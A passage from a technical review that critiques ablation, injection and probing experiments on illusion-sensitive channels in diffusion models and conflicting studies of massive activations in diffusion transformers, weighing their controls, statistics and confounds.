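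The highest-ranked channels are an exception to this pattern. Zeroing only the four channels with an effect size of at least 1.2 reduced Δ by 3.5%, or almost 0.9 percentage points per channel. The p-value was 0.025, which is weak evidence given that this was one of six cutoffs. All of these shares are rough because the intervals are wide and a channel's apparent contribution depends on which others are already at zero.

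Still, a stronger response doesn't reliably mean a greater influence. Channel 311, the most responsive in the layer, is the best example. Its d is positive, and removing the positive channels had no reliable effect on Δ at any cutoff. The 84 negative channels alone gave 36.2% of the 43.8%.

### What cross-validation measured

Ranka and Chopra had selected channels and measured the ablation on the same 35 pictures. They therefore repeated both steps with some pictures held out:

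| Procedure | Reduction in Δ | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Same pictures for both steps | 43.8% (mean) | interval excludes zero |
| Leave-one-out | 21.8% (median) | positive in 32 of 35 pictures |
| Five-fold | 8.7% (median) | positive in 4 of 5 folds |

Half of the pictures in the leave-one-out version had reductions between 8.2% and 30.8%. Ranka and Chopra interpret the fall from 43.8% to 21.8% as the expected result of selection bias.

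Another statement in the same appendix casts doubt on this. Ranka and Chopra say that all 140 channels were "maximally stable", which they define as significant in every fold. If each fold selected exactly these 140 channels, then ablating them for a held-out picture repeated the original calculation, with the same network, the same picture and the same channels set to zero. Each picture's Δ would fall by exactly as much as in the original experiment. Selection bias could then explain none of the drop, and all of it would come from reporting a median instead of a mean.

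Reporting the median reduction instead of the reduction in average Δ can halve the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ablation lowers Δ from 12 to 6 in one picture and by 20% in four others, which start at 2, 2, 1 and 1. The average Δ over the five pictures falls by 40%, but the median reduction is 20%.

The five-fold figure would have the same explanation, since it would come from the same per-picture values in groups of seven. Ranka and Chopra note that some held-out groups had a Δ close to zero, which produced extreme percentages. A median of five such numbers is very unstable. Comparing 21.8% with the median over all 35 pictures in the original experiment would settle the matter, but they don't report that median. If the two are about the same, there was no measurable selection bias.

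However, perfect stability is hard to believe with a cutoff of 0.5, because leaving out seven of the 35 pictures typically moves a channel's effect size by about 0.09, and dozens of the 140 channels lie within that distance of the cutoff. Many of them should drop out in at least one fold. Perhaps "significant" refers to a looser rule here, or the code reused the original list of channels, in which case the procedure would not be cross-validation. If the folds did select somewhat different channels, selection bias may explain part of the fall after all.

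The evidence shows only that zeroing the selected channels lowered Δ in most pictures. The 20% figure describes the typical picture better than the 44% figure.

### Differences without an illusion

The position and shape of the regions alone affect the activations, so even a reliable fall in Δ might be unrelated to illusions. In Ranka and Chopra's random-pixel control, the effect size in the attention layer at timestep 50 was −0.72. With the L2 norm, the effect size for the illusions was only 0.38.

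Ranka and Chopra subtract one effect size from the other and report an excess of 1.10, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.72. They take this as proof that the illusions have an effect beyond the geometry. The direction of the argument is reasonable, since a bias towards negative values can't explain a positive Δ. But the size of the excess means little, because the two effect sizes have different denominators. The network responds similarly to all random-pixel images, so their Δ may vary very little between images. A raw difference of −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give an effect size of −0.7, even though −0.07 is tiny compared with a Δ of 3.24. Ranka and Chopra's table for this control reports only effect sizes, so the relative size of the raw differences is unknown.

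The baseline is also unstable. At timestep 150, the random-pixel effect size in the attention layer was only −0.14, and the interval for the excess just included zero.

The counterparts on a white background are more worrying for the ablation. In the three chosen layers, Δ was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the illusions as for the counterparts, so 22% to 45% of the signal remained without the illusion. The 43.8% reduction falls within that range, so the ablation could in principle have removed only the part of Δ that is unrelated to the illusion. In the attention layer, the difference between illusions and counterparts was not quite significant, with an effect size of 0.33 and an interval from −0.004 to 0.727.

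Running the same ablation on the counterparts would test this directly. If the 140 channels carry the illusion, zeroing them should reduce Δ, in raw units, more in the illusion pictures than in the counterparts. Ranka and Chopra don't report this test. Their random channel sets can't replace it, because they show only that the selected channels affect Δ more than other channels do, whatever Δ consists of.

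### Values that the residual connection carries forward

The readout has a further problem, which comes from the wiring of the bottleneck. The church model uses diffusers, a software library for diffusion models. An adapted copy of its code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and software, runs a convolutional block, then the attention layer, then a second convolutional block. It creates the attention layer with its residual connection switched on. The attention layer's output is therefore

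output = (input + what attention computes) / scale

An older version of the layer, also on Hugging Face, contains the same addition. The configuration of a closely related church model there sets the scale to 1, so the input passes through at full strength.

The attention layer's input is the output of the first bottleneck layer, where Ranka and Chopra zeroed 140 channels. They recorded activations with forward hooks on whole blocks, so the recorded output includes the input that the block adds back. Unless they corrected for this, zeroing the channels would change Δ even if the attention layer ignored them.

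The published numbers are consistent with the attention layer's readout being largely a copy of the first bottleneck layer's. Δ was 3.47 in the first bottleneck layer and 3.24 in the attention layer. The L2 effect sizes were 0.40 and 0.38, and channel 311 had nearly the same effect size in both layers. If the attention layer substantially changed the signal, all three measures would be unlikely to stay so close.

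Comparing against random sets of channels doesn't solve this problem. Ranka and Chopra chose the 140 channels because their activations differ between regions a and b. Even if the next layer were only a copy of this one, removing those channels should reduce the difference more than removing random ones. The p-value of 0.008 would then result from how the channels were chosen, and would not be evidence of what the next layer does with them.

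However, copying alone can't explain the effect if the readout is a plain average over channels. A channel that is more active in region b lowers that average Δ, so zeroing it in a copy should raise Δ, but zeroing the negative channels lowered it.

### The puzzle of the negative channels

Ranka and Chopra call the negative channels suppressors. They say these channels are more active in region b, so zeroing them mainly lowers the activation there, "amplifying the measured differential". But lower activation in region b would make Δ larger, and the measured Δ became smaller.

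Suppose one negative channel has a value of 2 in region a and 5 in region b, and the other channels add up to 10 in region a and 4 in region b. Δ is then 12 − 9 = 3. If the negative channel is set to zero, Δ becomes 10 − 4 = 6. By this account, the ablation should have doubled the signal, but zeroing the 84 negative channels reduced it by 36.2%.

Two other accounts predict the right direction. In the first, the attention layer uses the channels as suppressors by subtracting them from the rest of the readout. Suppose the rest of the readout is 10 in region a and 9 in region b. Subtracting the channel's values, 2 and 5, leaves 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. Zeroing the channel removes the suppression, and Δ falls to 1. In a real network, the subtraction would also have to outweigh the copy of the channel that arrives over the residual connection.

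The second account does not depend on what the attention layer does. Activations can be negative, and the L2 norm measures only their size. A channel with a value of −4 in region a and −2 in region b has a negative d, because −4 is less than −2. But its size is larger in region a, so it adds to an L2 version of Δ, and zeroing it makes Δ smaller even if the attention layer only copies its input. However, positive channels with positive values should contribute in the same way, and removing the positive channels did almost nothing. For this account to hold, those channels would need enough negative values for the effects to cancel. That is possible, but nothing in the published results confirms it.

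The three accounts predict different changes in the two regions:

| Account | Region a | Region b | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranka and Chopra's explanation | falls slightly | falls more | rises |
| The attention layer subtracts the channels | rises slightly | rises more | falls |
| The readout counts the size of negative values | falls more | falls slightly | falls |

The reduction would show that the next layer uses the channels only if the second account is correct. Reporting the two regions separately before and after the ablation would distinguish that account from the others. Recomputing Δ from the 372 channels that Ranka and Chopra did not ablate would also show whether any of the reduction remains without the copied zeros.

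## Illusion-sensitive channels: no detected effect on the image

Ranka and Chopra also tested whether the illusion-sensitive channels affect the image the network produces. They found no effect in any of four models and call these representations "perceptual phantoms", meaning that they take part in the network's internal processing but never appear in its output. However, several of the pixel tests could not have detected an effect.

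### The shift fraction

The main test is an injection. Ranka and Chopra ran the model on the white-background counterpart, Xr, of each illusion picture, X. They replaced one layer's activations with those from X and measured whether the brightness of regions a and b moved apart. They report the result as a shift fraction:

shift fraction = (Δ_patched − Δ_clean) / (Δ_X − Δ_Xr + ε)

Each Δ is now a difference in pixel brightness, region a minus region b, rather than in activation. Δ_patched comes from the reconstruction of Xr with the injected activations and Δ_clean from the reconstruction without them. The denominator compares the two original pictures. Here ε is a small constant, not noise. The fraction is 0 if the injection did not change the brightness difference and 1 if the counterpart took on the whole brightness difference of the illusion picture.

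The denominator is an odd measure for an illusion because the two patches have the same physical colour, so any brightness difference between the regions must come mostly from the background inside the boxes. Suppose two grey patches have a value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Patch a lies on a dark background of 40 and patch b on a light one of 220, and background fills 20% of each box. Δ_X is then 0.2 × (40 − 220) = −36, and Δ_Xr is 0 because both backgrounds there are white.

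People see patch a as lighter. If the injection made patch a lighter by 5, the average over its box would rise by 4, and the shift fraction would be 4 / (−36) = −0.11. A shift toward what people see would be negative in this picture. In illusions where a patch seems to take on the colour of its surroundings, it would be positive, so real shifts could cancel out in an average over both kinds.

Brightness is also a poor measure for some of these pictures. Ranka and Chopra note elsewhere that nine of the 35 vary in colour but almost not at all in brightness. A change of hue in those nine would barely affect the measurement, and their denominators are probably close to zero.

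### Injection in four models

Ranka and Chopra used DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise and can run backwards, from a picture to the noise that would produce it. In one version of the test, they injected activations while the church model reconstructed a picture in 20 steps. They report shift fractions of about zero for this version but give no figures.

The published figures come from a single-step version, in which they added noise to the counterpart, injected the activations and took one denoising step:

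| Model and layer | Mean shift fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Church model, attention layer (mid_attn_0) | +0.0043 | −0.0012 to +0.0137 |
| Church model, first bottleneck layer (mid_resnet_0) | +0.0037 | −0.0018 to +0.0133 |
| Church model, decoder layer for comparison | −0.0020 | −0.0047 to +0.0004 |
| Bedroom model | +0.005 | −0.004 to +0.016 |
| LDM-CelebA-HQ, a U-Net for compressed images of faces | −0.0004 | −0.001 to +0.000 |
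| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer | −0.0004 | −0.001 to +0.001 |

The church results in the table are for timestep 50. Starting from timestep 980, where almost nothing of the picture is left, also gave fractions within 0.0014 of zero.

All the intervals are narrow and include zero. Ranka and Chopra also report that every picture in the last three models had a shift fraction below 0.1. That criterion has no lower limit, so the −0.11 in the invented example would also meet it.

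### The failed positive control

To check whether the single-step test could detect anything, Ranka and Chopra injected a brightness offset of two standard deviations into the illusion region. The test should have detected this easily, but the median shift fraction was only +0.002. Swapping in the whole attention layer from the illusion picture gave +0.001, but this swap is too similar to the intervention under test to be a useful control.

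The paper correctly concludes that a single step "does not transmit *any* injected activation difference into pixels". The single-step results therefore can't be used as evidence, because a test that misses a deliberate brightness offset would also miss an illusion.

The reason may be that brightening a patch in one denoising step would require the network to predict noise very unlike real noise. At timestep 50 the noise has a weight of only about 0.17, so a change in the network's noise prediction changes the estimated picture by only about 0.17 times as much. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and making a patch brighter by 0.1 would require the predicted noise to fall by almost 0.6 on average over the patch. Real noise averaged over a patch of 40 by 40 pixels typically lies within 0.025 of zero, so the network would have to predict an average more than 20 times that size, which it has not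 learned to do.

The results for the bedroom, face and transformer models all come from the single-step test, so the claim that the phantom is "universal" has little support. The single-step test also can't rule out that the 20-step null result comes from later steps correcting the change, although Ranka and Chopra used it for that purpose.

The 20-step injection in the church model withstands this objection but has another problem. The activations from the illusion picture had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with those they replaced, where 1 means the same direction. Ranka and Chopra consider anything well below 0.9 to be outside the normal range for the counterpart. Matching the mean and variance didn't help. They accept that this mismatch explains why the injection fails, and they base the phantom claim on ablations within the illusion pictures.

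### Ablation and amplification in the illusion pictures

For this test Ranka and Chopra added noise to each illusion picture up to timestep 150 and reconstructed it in 20 steps, with and without the selected channels in the first bottleneck layer. A positive value means that the ablation increased the brightness difference between the regions:

| Channels set to zero | Number | Mean shift fraction | 95% interval |
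|---|---|---|---|
| all selected | 140 | +0.011 | +0.001 to +0.025 |
| negative d only | 84 | +0.008 | +0.001 to +0.021 |
| positive d only | 56 | +0.001 | −0.000 to +0.003 |
| random set 1 | 140 | −0.001 | −0.010 to +0.004 |
| random set 2 | 140 | +0.006 | +0.000 to +0.013 |
| random set 3 | 140 | +0.017 | −0.000 to +0.043 |

The interval for the selected channels excludes zero, but one of the three random sets had a larger effect, which gives an empirical p-value of 2/4, or 0.5. The test found no effect specific to the selected channels, though with three random sets the lowest possible p-value was 0.25.

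Ranka and Chopra call the positive sign the opposite of what they expected, but in the invented example it would be the expected sign. If the model made patch a slightly lighter, as people see it, this would partly offset the darker background in the box, so removing that shift would make the total difference larger. The random sets vary too much for me to draw a conclusion from this, but the sign isn't evidence against an illusion effect.

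They also multiplied the channels by factors from 0 to 3 and looked for a steady change in the brightness difference. The correlations were all near zero, and their intervals included zero.

These results are better evidence than the single-step ones because the channels were changed over 20 steps and the model worked on its usual activations for that picture. They still lack a positive control. At timestep 150 the picture has a weight of about 0.89 and the noise 0.46, and averaging over a 40-by-40-pixel patch removes nearly all of the noise. The network's input therefore gives the patch's average colour to within about 1% of the full range, so the network is unlikely to recolour the patch, whatever the bottleneck contains.

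### Tracing the injection through a transformer

Ranka and Chopra looked for a mechanism in DiT-XL/2, which has 28 blocks numbered 0 to 27. The illusion signal was strongest at block 26, with an effect size of 0.71. When they injected the illusion picture's activations there, the cosine similarity with the normal run at block 27 dropped to 0.819. For two vectors of equal length, that is a difference of about 60% of their length.

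They conclude that the attention and normalisation inside block 27 absorb the change, but they give no number for how much of it remained afterwards. Because of its residual connections, the block would have to compute almost the exact opposite of the change to cancel it.

Injecting into blocks 22 to 27 at once gave a mean pixel shift of 0.00004, in the same direction as the baseline in 45% of cases. Ranka and Chopra attribute this to "self-correcting dynamics", but no block comes after block 27 to make a correction. If they replaced block 27's entire output, the model made the noise prediction for the illusion picture.

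The swap may have had no detected effect simply because both pictures received the same noise. The network's task is to predict the noise, so a perfect network would then make the same prediction for both. Swapping one prediction for the other would leave the result unchanged, whether or not the model uses the illusion-sensitive channels.

For the U-Net, they propose a different mechanism, in which the decoder relies on skip connections that carry little of the illusion signal. With the L2 norm, the effect size was 0.38 in the bottleneck's attention layer and at most 0.28 in the encoder layers that stand in for the skip connections. But it was 0.33 in the first decoder layer, so the signal seems to enter the decoder through the main path.

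### Are the channels "read-only"?

Ranka and Chopra also measured the effect on the whole picture instead of two regions. They reconstructed each illusion picture with and without the selected channels and computed the mean squared error between the two reconstructions. They compared this error with the average for five random sets of channels at each timestep. If removing the selected channels disturbs the picture less than removing random ones, they call the selected channels more "read-only".

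The table shows how much more or less the picture changed than with random channels:

| Starting timestep | All selected, mid_resnet_0 | All selected, mid_attn_0 | Positive d only, mid_resnet_0 | Positive d only, mid_attn_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +18% | −14% | −22% | −57% |
| 150 | +21% | −9% | −36% | −61% |
| 300 | +16% | −1% | −50% | −51% |
| 600 | +11% | −13% | −44% | −44% |
| 900 | +9% | −2% | −61% | −72% |

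Ranka and Chopra emphasise the 9% to 14% reduction at mid_attn_0 for the two main timesteps, 50 and 150. At mid_resnet_0, where they had shown an internal effect, the selected channels disturbed the image 18% to 21% more than random ones. They interpret this contrast as evidence that the signal becomes more read-only downstream.

The name overstates the result, because removing the selected channels still changes the picture 86% to 91% as much as removing random channels does. Grant and colleagues define a stricter standard, the behavioural null-space, which contains only changes to the activations that leave the later computation's output exactly the same. The selected channels do not meet this standard in either layer.

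The difference from random sets may also be due to chance. Five sets are too few for a small p-value, and Ranka and Chopra don't report how much results varied among the five. The results at the five starting timesteps are not independent confirmations, because they use the same pictures.

The much larger reductions for the positive channels are probably just due to ablating fewer channels. The tables give only one random baseline per timestep, apparently for sets of 140 channels, but only 56 of the selected channels at mid_resnet_0 have a positive d. If the error grows in proportion to the number of channels, ablating 56 random channels would give an error 60% lower than ablating 140. The reported reductions at mid_attn_0 are 57% and 61%. The number of positive channels in that layer isn't given, but if it is also about 56, any 56 channels would be expected to give similar reductions.

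On the same assumption, ablating the positive channels at mid_resnet_0 caused more error than their number would predict. At timestep 50, it caused 78% as much error as ablating the random sets, with 40% as many channels, or about twice as much error per channel.

Proportional growth in error is only a rough guide. At mid_attn_0 and timestep 50, the errors from removing the positive and negative channels separately added up to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, while removing them together gave an error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Removing random sets of 56 channels that match the selected channels in activation size would settle the question.

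### Information that is present but unused

A network can certainly hold information that it doesn't use for a given task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed equally many random directions:

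| Property | Accuracy of the classifier | Word accuracy, intact | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| type of name | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

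The classifier could find the start and end of phrases, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties studied, the classifier's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much damage removal caused. This null result is much more convincing than the phantom result because the same procedure caused large losses for other properties, which shows that the readout could change.

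However, the effect depends on whether the word is masked, and the figures above are for unmasked words. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. They also suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have used the phrase boundaries.

A removal may also leave some of the information behind. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured this with separate classifiers, again in BERT. It scored each intervention's completeness, which is 1 if the intervention changes the target property entirely as intended. In the last layer, the two removal methods scored about 0.30 and 0.33, while four methods that switched the subject between singular and plural scored 0.73 to 1.00. For a property with two values,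 a completeness of 0.33 means that the classifier still favoured one of them by about 83% to 17% on average.

Canby and colleagues suspect that the idea of removal is part of the problem, since the subject of an English sentence is always either singular or plural. Their classifiers had not been trained on activations that encode neither, so the low scores may partly reflect classifier errors on unfamiliar inputs.

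Ranka and Chopra discuss this work and argue that incomplete removal can't explain their null result. They note that injection and amplification also had no effect, and that ablating the selected channels at mid_attn_0 changed the picture less than ablating random ones. The injection tests can't support that argument, given the failed control and the mismatch in activations. The smaller change doesn't exclude incomplete removal either. If the remaining 372 channels hold the same information, later layers can make up for the loss, and the picture will change less. By their own measure, more than half of the illusion signal remained one layer after the ablation.

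Interventions can also mislead in the other direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how, using a network with three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit carries the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so it is causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but the output would change if it weren't.

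Suppose x is 1 and the researcher copies values from a run where x is 5. Copying either h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. But copying only their sum and keeping their original difference sets h₁ to 3 and h₂ to 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention appears to show where the network stores x, although it changed the output through a unit that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Copying activations along one learned direction in a feedforward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying the entire layer slightly increased it. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Researchers dispute how much such cases matter. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

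A true perceptual phantom would resemble h₁ in its effect on the image. The dormant unit is more relevant to the 43.8% reduction in the next layer, since zeroing 140 channels might activate a pathway that normally does nothing. Ranka and Chopra credit Makelov and colleagues with the distinction between "harmless" and "pernicious" changes of this sort. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) instead credits Grant and colleagues and treats the earlier work as an example of the pernicious kind.

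### Illusions in partly inverted pictures

*The Art of Deception* did find illusion effects in pixels, using colour pictures from the same GVIL collection. It ran DDIM backwards from each picture towards noise, stopped after a few steps, and checked whether the patches had shifted in the direction that people see. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the patches shifted this way in 80.3% of the GVIL pictures after five steps and 96.7% after ten, compared with 21.3% for the model's autoencoder alone. The paper's supplement shows the same kind of shift in DeepFloyd, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, so the shift doesn't require compression.

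The explanation in *The Art of Deception* is that the model maps unusual pictures onto what it has learned about natural ones, and makes errors similar to those of human vision. Ranka and Chopra acknowledge the apparent conflict with their own result. They suggest, without testing it, that noise affects coarse and fine detail differently and so destroys the surroundings faster than the patch, and that the shifts along the way to noise are separate from the representations inside the network.

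Both results can be right without that explanation, because they concern different pictures. *The Art of Deception* measured pictures partway through inversion to noise, while Ranka and Chopra measured reconstructions made by denoising. A good reconstruction restores the original colours, and the training loss penalises a patch that comes out lighter than the original. An illusion could therefore influence the intermediate pictures and be absent from the final one.

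Ranka and Chopra don't report running the inversion in the church model with the 140 channels set to zero. That test would connect the two lines of work. If zeroing these channels reduced the human-like shift more than zeroing random sets of channels did, the 140 channels would have a visible effect.

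## Massive activations: similar removals, opposite conclusions

Zeroing the illusion-sensitive channels had no clear effect of its own on the finished picture, but zeroing massive activations visibly damages the picture. Massive activations are a few channels in diffusion transformers with far larger values than the rest. Researchers interpret the damage differently. In October 2025 one team concluded that these channels serve fine detail and hardly affect what the picture shows, while in May 2026 another team concluded that they carry the picture's meaning.

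### Channels with extreme values

*Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation massive if it is about 100 times as large as the median in its layer. In Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a text-to-image transformer with 24 blocks and 1,536 channels, the massive activations are in channel 810. They are in channel 676 in SD3.5 and in channels 154 and 1446 in Flux. Within each model, these channels are the same for every picture, and their values are extreme at every image token. In language models, massive activations mostly occur at a few special tokens, such as the first.

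The table gives each channel's mean and its spread across the tokens of a picture, with channels ranked by average size:

| Model | Largest channel | Second | Tenth | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | −44.5 ± 0.5 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | −0.2 ± 2.4 | 0.21 |
| Flux | 40.7 ± 4.0 | −31.6 ± 8.5 | −0.4 ± 3.2 | 0.13 |

Gan and colleagues conclude that massive activations hold little local information, because they vary little relative to their mean. This is plausible for SD3.5, where channel 676 is nearly constant, but doubtful for Flux, where both massive channels vary more between tokens, in absolute terms, than the tenth channel does.

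The extreme values seem to come from α, the factor that scales each block's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 10 for channel 810, the massive channel, and 0.2 for an ordinary channel, and that each block computes a value of 1 for both. After six blocks, channel 810 has gained 60 and the ordinary channel 1.2. The evidence for this mechanism is that α peaks sharply at the same channel as the activations. The team did not test whether changing α removes the massive activations.

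*Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, by largely the same team, found that the massive activations in SD3 stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise level fell. The paper takes this as a sign that the timestep controls them and the prompt hardly matters. But a channel's average size can stay the same while its values shift from one part of the picture to another, so the prompt could still affect where the channel is strongest.

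### Zeroing one channel in one block

For the ablation, Gan and colleagues zeroed the massive channel in the output of a single SD3 block and let the remaining blocks run as usual. They then scored the pictures from the ablated and intact models and counted how often the ablated model won:

| Score | What it estimates | Win rate of the ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | match with the prompt | 0.512 |
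| BLIP score | match with the prompt | 0.462 |
| HPSv2.1 | human preference | 0.028 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | aesthetic appeal | 0.078 |

A rate of 0.5 means neither model did better overall. In the published examples, the ablated pictures keep their objects, colours and layout but lose texture and small parts such as eyes and hair. The team concludes that massive activations are crucial for local detail but barely affect content.

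The win rates give weaker support for the second half of that conclusion. A win rate shows how often one picture scored higher than the other but not by how much, so the match with the prompt could have become slightly worse in many pictures. If there were 500 pairs, a rate of 0.462 would be 1.7 standard errors below 0.5. The two quality scores don't isolate detail, because people may also dislike a picture for its colours or composition.

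As a control, the team zeroed an equal number of random non-massive channels and saw almost no change, but published this result only as example pictures. For SD3, the control removed just one ordinary channel out of 1,536. (The appendix names channel 293 instead of 810 for SD3, presumably by mistake.) Removing a very large value also causes layer normalisation to enlarge the other values, an effect the control doesn't reproduce. Removing a value of 150 would make the other normalised values almost four times as large if their standard deviation before normalisation is 1, and about a quarter larger if it is 5. This rescaling could account for some of the lost detail.

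### Detail guidance and the prompt

Gan and colleagues also used the ablated model to improve pictures. At each step they computed the normal prediction D and the ablated prediction D_m, and pushed the result away from the ablated one:

D̂ = D + w · (D − D_m)

They call this detail guidance. If D_m lacked only fine detail, the push should add detail and leave the match with the prompt roughly where it was. The BLIP scores show what happened with and without classifier-free guidance (CFG):

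| Model | Neither | Detail guidance only | CFG only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| SD3.5 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| Flux | 57.6 | 80.6 | 87.8 | 86.2 |

Without CFG, detail guidance raised the match with the prompt by 10 to 23 points, so the difference between the two predictions seems to contain more than texture. A milder explanation is that pictures made without CFG are often malformed, and any method that makes them clearer also makes their content easier to recognise. This explanation fits the small losses seen when CFG is already on.

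A later test is harder to explain that way. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested SD3 on T2I-CompBench, which checks whether objects have the colours, shapes and textures that the prompt asks for. Detail guidance alone scored 58.6 for colour, 58.1 for shape and 58.0 for texture, compared with 53.6, 51.2 and 52.5 for CFG alone. Channels with minimal influence on content would be unlikely to produce such an improvement.

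### Zeroing the top channels in every block

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) tested five text-to-image transformers. Four of them process image tokens and text tokens in two parallel streams that exchange information through attention. The fifth, SANA1.5, has only one stream.

For each picture, layer and stream, they averaged each channel over the tokens and ranked the channels by the absolute value of this mean. They then zeroed the top k or bottom k channels at all layers and timesteps, treating the two streams separately. They generated 5,000 pictures per model, five for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and repeated the test with the longer prompts from GenAI-Bench.

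Zeroing the top channels sharply reduced both prompt alignment and picture quality, while zeroing the bottom channels had little effect. Turri and colleagues publish these results as curves over k, without a table of exact values. Prompt alignment fell by a similar amount in both streams, but the models still made fairly plausible pictures after channels in the text stream were zeroed, whereas zeroing those in the image stream produced heavy artefacts. Turri and colleagues conclude that massive activations are "the main carriers of semantic information".

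The fall in alignment in the image stream is weak evidence for that. A ruined picture matches no prompt, so its CLIP score falls regardless of what the removed channels carried. The text-stream result is more specific, because alignment fell more than plausibility. But the text stream brings the prompt into the network, so damaging it should weaken the prompt's influence even if the damaged channels have no special role.

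### Which differences matter

The two studies differ in nearly every part of the design:

| | Gan and colleagues, 2025 | Turri and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | SD3 | FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image, SANA1.5 |
| Channels | one fixed channel | top k, chosen anew for each picture and layer |
| Layers | one block | all |
| Timesteps | apparently all | all (1 to 28 steps, depending on the model) |
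| Streams | image | image and text, separately |
| Prompt alignment | CLIP score, BLIP score | CLIP score, ImageReward |
| Quality | HPSv2.1, LAION-Aesthetics | aesthetic score, Fréchet Inception Distance |
| Reported as | win rate against the intact model | percentage of the intact model's score |
| Control | equal number of random channels | bottom k |

The number of layers is probably the most important difference. After a removal in one block, the later blocks probably rebuild the channel, since massive activations occur in all layers of SD3. Removing the channel from all 57 blocks of FLUX.1-dev prevents the network from restoring it for long. Over 28 timesteps, this takes 1,596 interventions per picture, compared with 28 for a single block.

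The number of channels could matter just as much. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, developed the test that Turri and colleagues extended. They zeroed coordinates of the vector that tells each block the image class and timestep, in a transformer called REPA. This vector has 1,152 coordinates, and its effect reaches the whole network:

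| Coordinates removed | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.2 | 29.7 |
| 2 largest | 7.8 | 29.6 |
| 8 largest | 523.8 | 22.7 |
| 762 smallest | 9.2 | 29.2 |
| 1,110 smallest | 56.2 | 22.2 |

The largest coordinates seem hardly to matter when two are removed, but everything seems to depend on them when eight are removed. A similar jump in effect between removing one channel and removing many could explain why the two studies of massive activations reached opposite conclusions, even if both used the same model.

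Pham and colleagues conclude that the large coordinates carry the semantic information. The collapse alone doesn't establish this, because the vector is the sum of a class part and a timestep part. In REPA, the vectors for different classes have a cosine similarity above 0.99, so most of the vector's length is common to all classes. Removing the largest coordinates may have destroyed the timestep information the network needs to remove the right amount of noise, which would ruin pictures of any class.

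The choice of scores can't explain the whole disagreement, since both studies used CLIP to measure alignment. How the scores were reported matters more, because a win rate counts a CLIP score that drops by a third the same as one that drops by 1%, as a single loss. The choice of stream is an unlikely cause, because Turri and colleagues found a similar fall in alignment for both streams. The choice of model can't be ruled out, since they did not test SD3.

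Neither team reports removing channels 154 and 1446 from FLUX.1-dev first in one block and then in all of them. This test would show how much the effect of removing them depends on the number of layers.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that an image's appearance can change without its content changing. When *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suppressed tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention, the images still matched their prompts, but their appearance drifted. The study concerns tokens rather than channels, so it shows only that such a split is possible.

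### Why the bottom channels are a weak control

Zeroing a channel that is already close to zero barely changes the input to the next layer, so the image will stay largely intact whether or not the model uses that channel. A comparison between zeroing the top k channels and zeroing the bottom k is mostly between a large disturbance and a tiny one.

If the spreads in the first table are standard deviations, zeroing channel 676 in SD3.5 changes each token by about 44.5, while zeroing the tenth-ranked channel typically changes it by about 2.4. It would take about 350 channels like the tenth to produce a change of the same length as zeroing channel 676. The bottom channels have even smaller means, although they may still vary between tokens. A control matched to the size of the change would be fairer, even if finding enough ordinary channels is difficult.

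The ranking rule creates a second problem. It selects top channels whose means are far from zero and bottom channels whose means are close to it. Zeroing therefore mainly deletes a large constant from the top channels, while for the bottom channels it is nearly the same as mean ablation. These are different kinds of intervention, and only the one on the top channels forces the network into a highly unusual state. In SD3.5, zero is 89 standard deviations from the mean of channel 676.

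Replacing the massive channels with their means (mean ablation) would help separate the two effects, but neither team reports doing this. In SD3.5 it would change channel 676 by only about 0.5 and leave the normalisation almost unchanged. If detail or content still suffered, the small differences between tokens would matter. If the image stayed intact, the network would mainly need the constant, which carries no information about what the image shows.

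The bottom channels aren't necessarily useless, either. Pham and colleagues found that removing a few hundred small coordinates from the conditioning vector had little effect, but removing 1,110 ruined the pictures.

### Maps and transport between prompts

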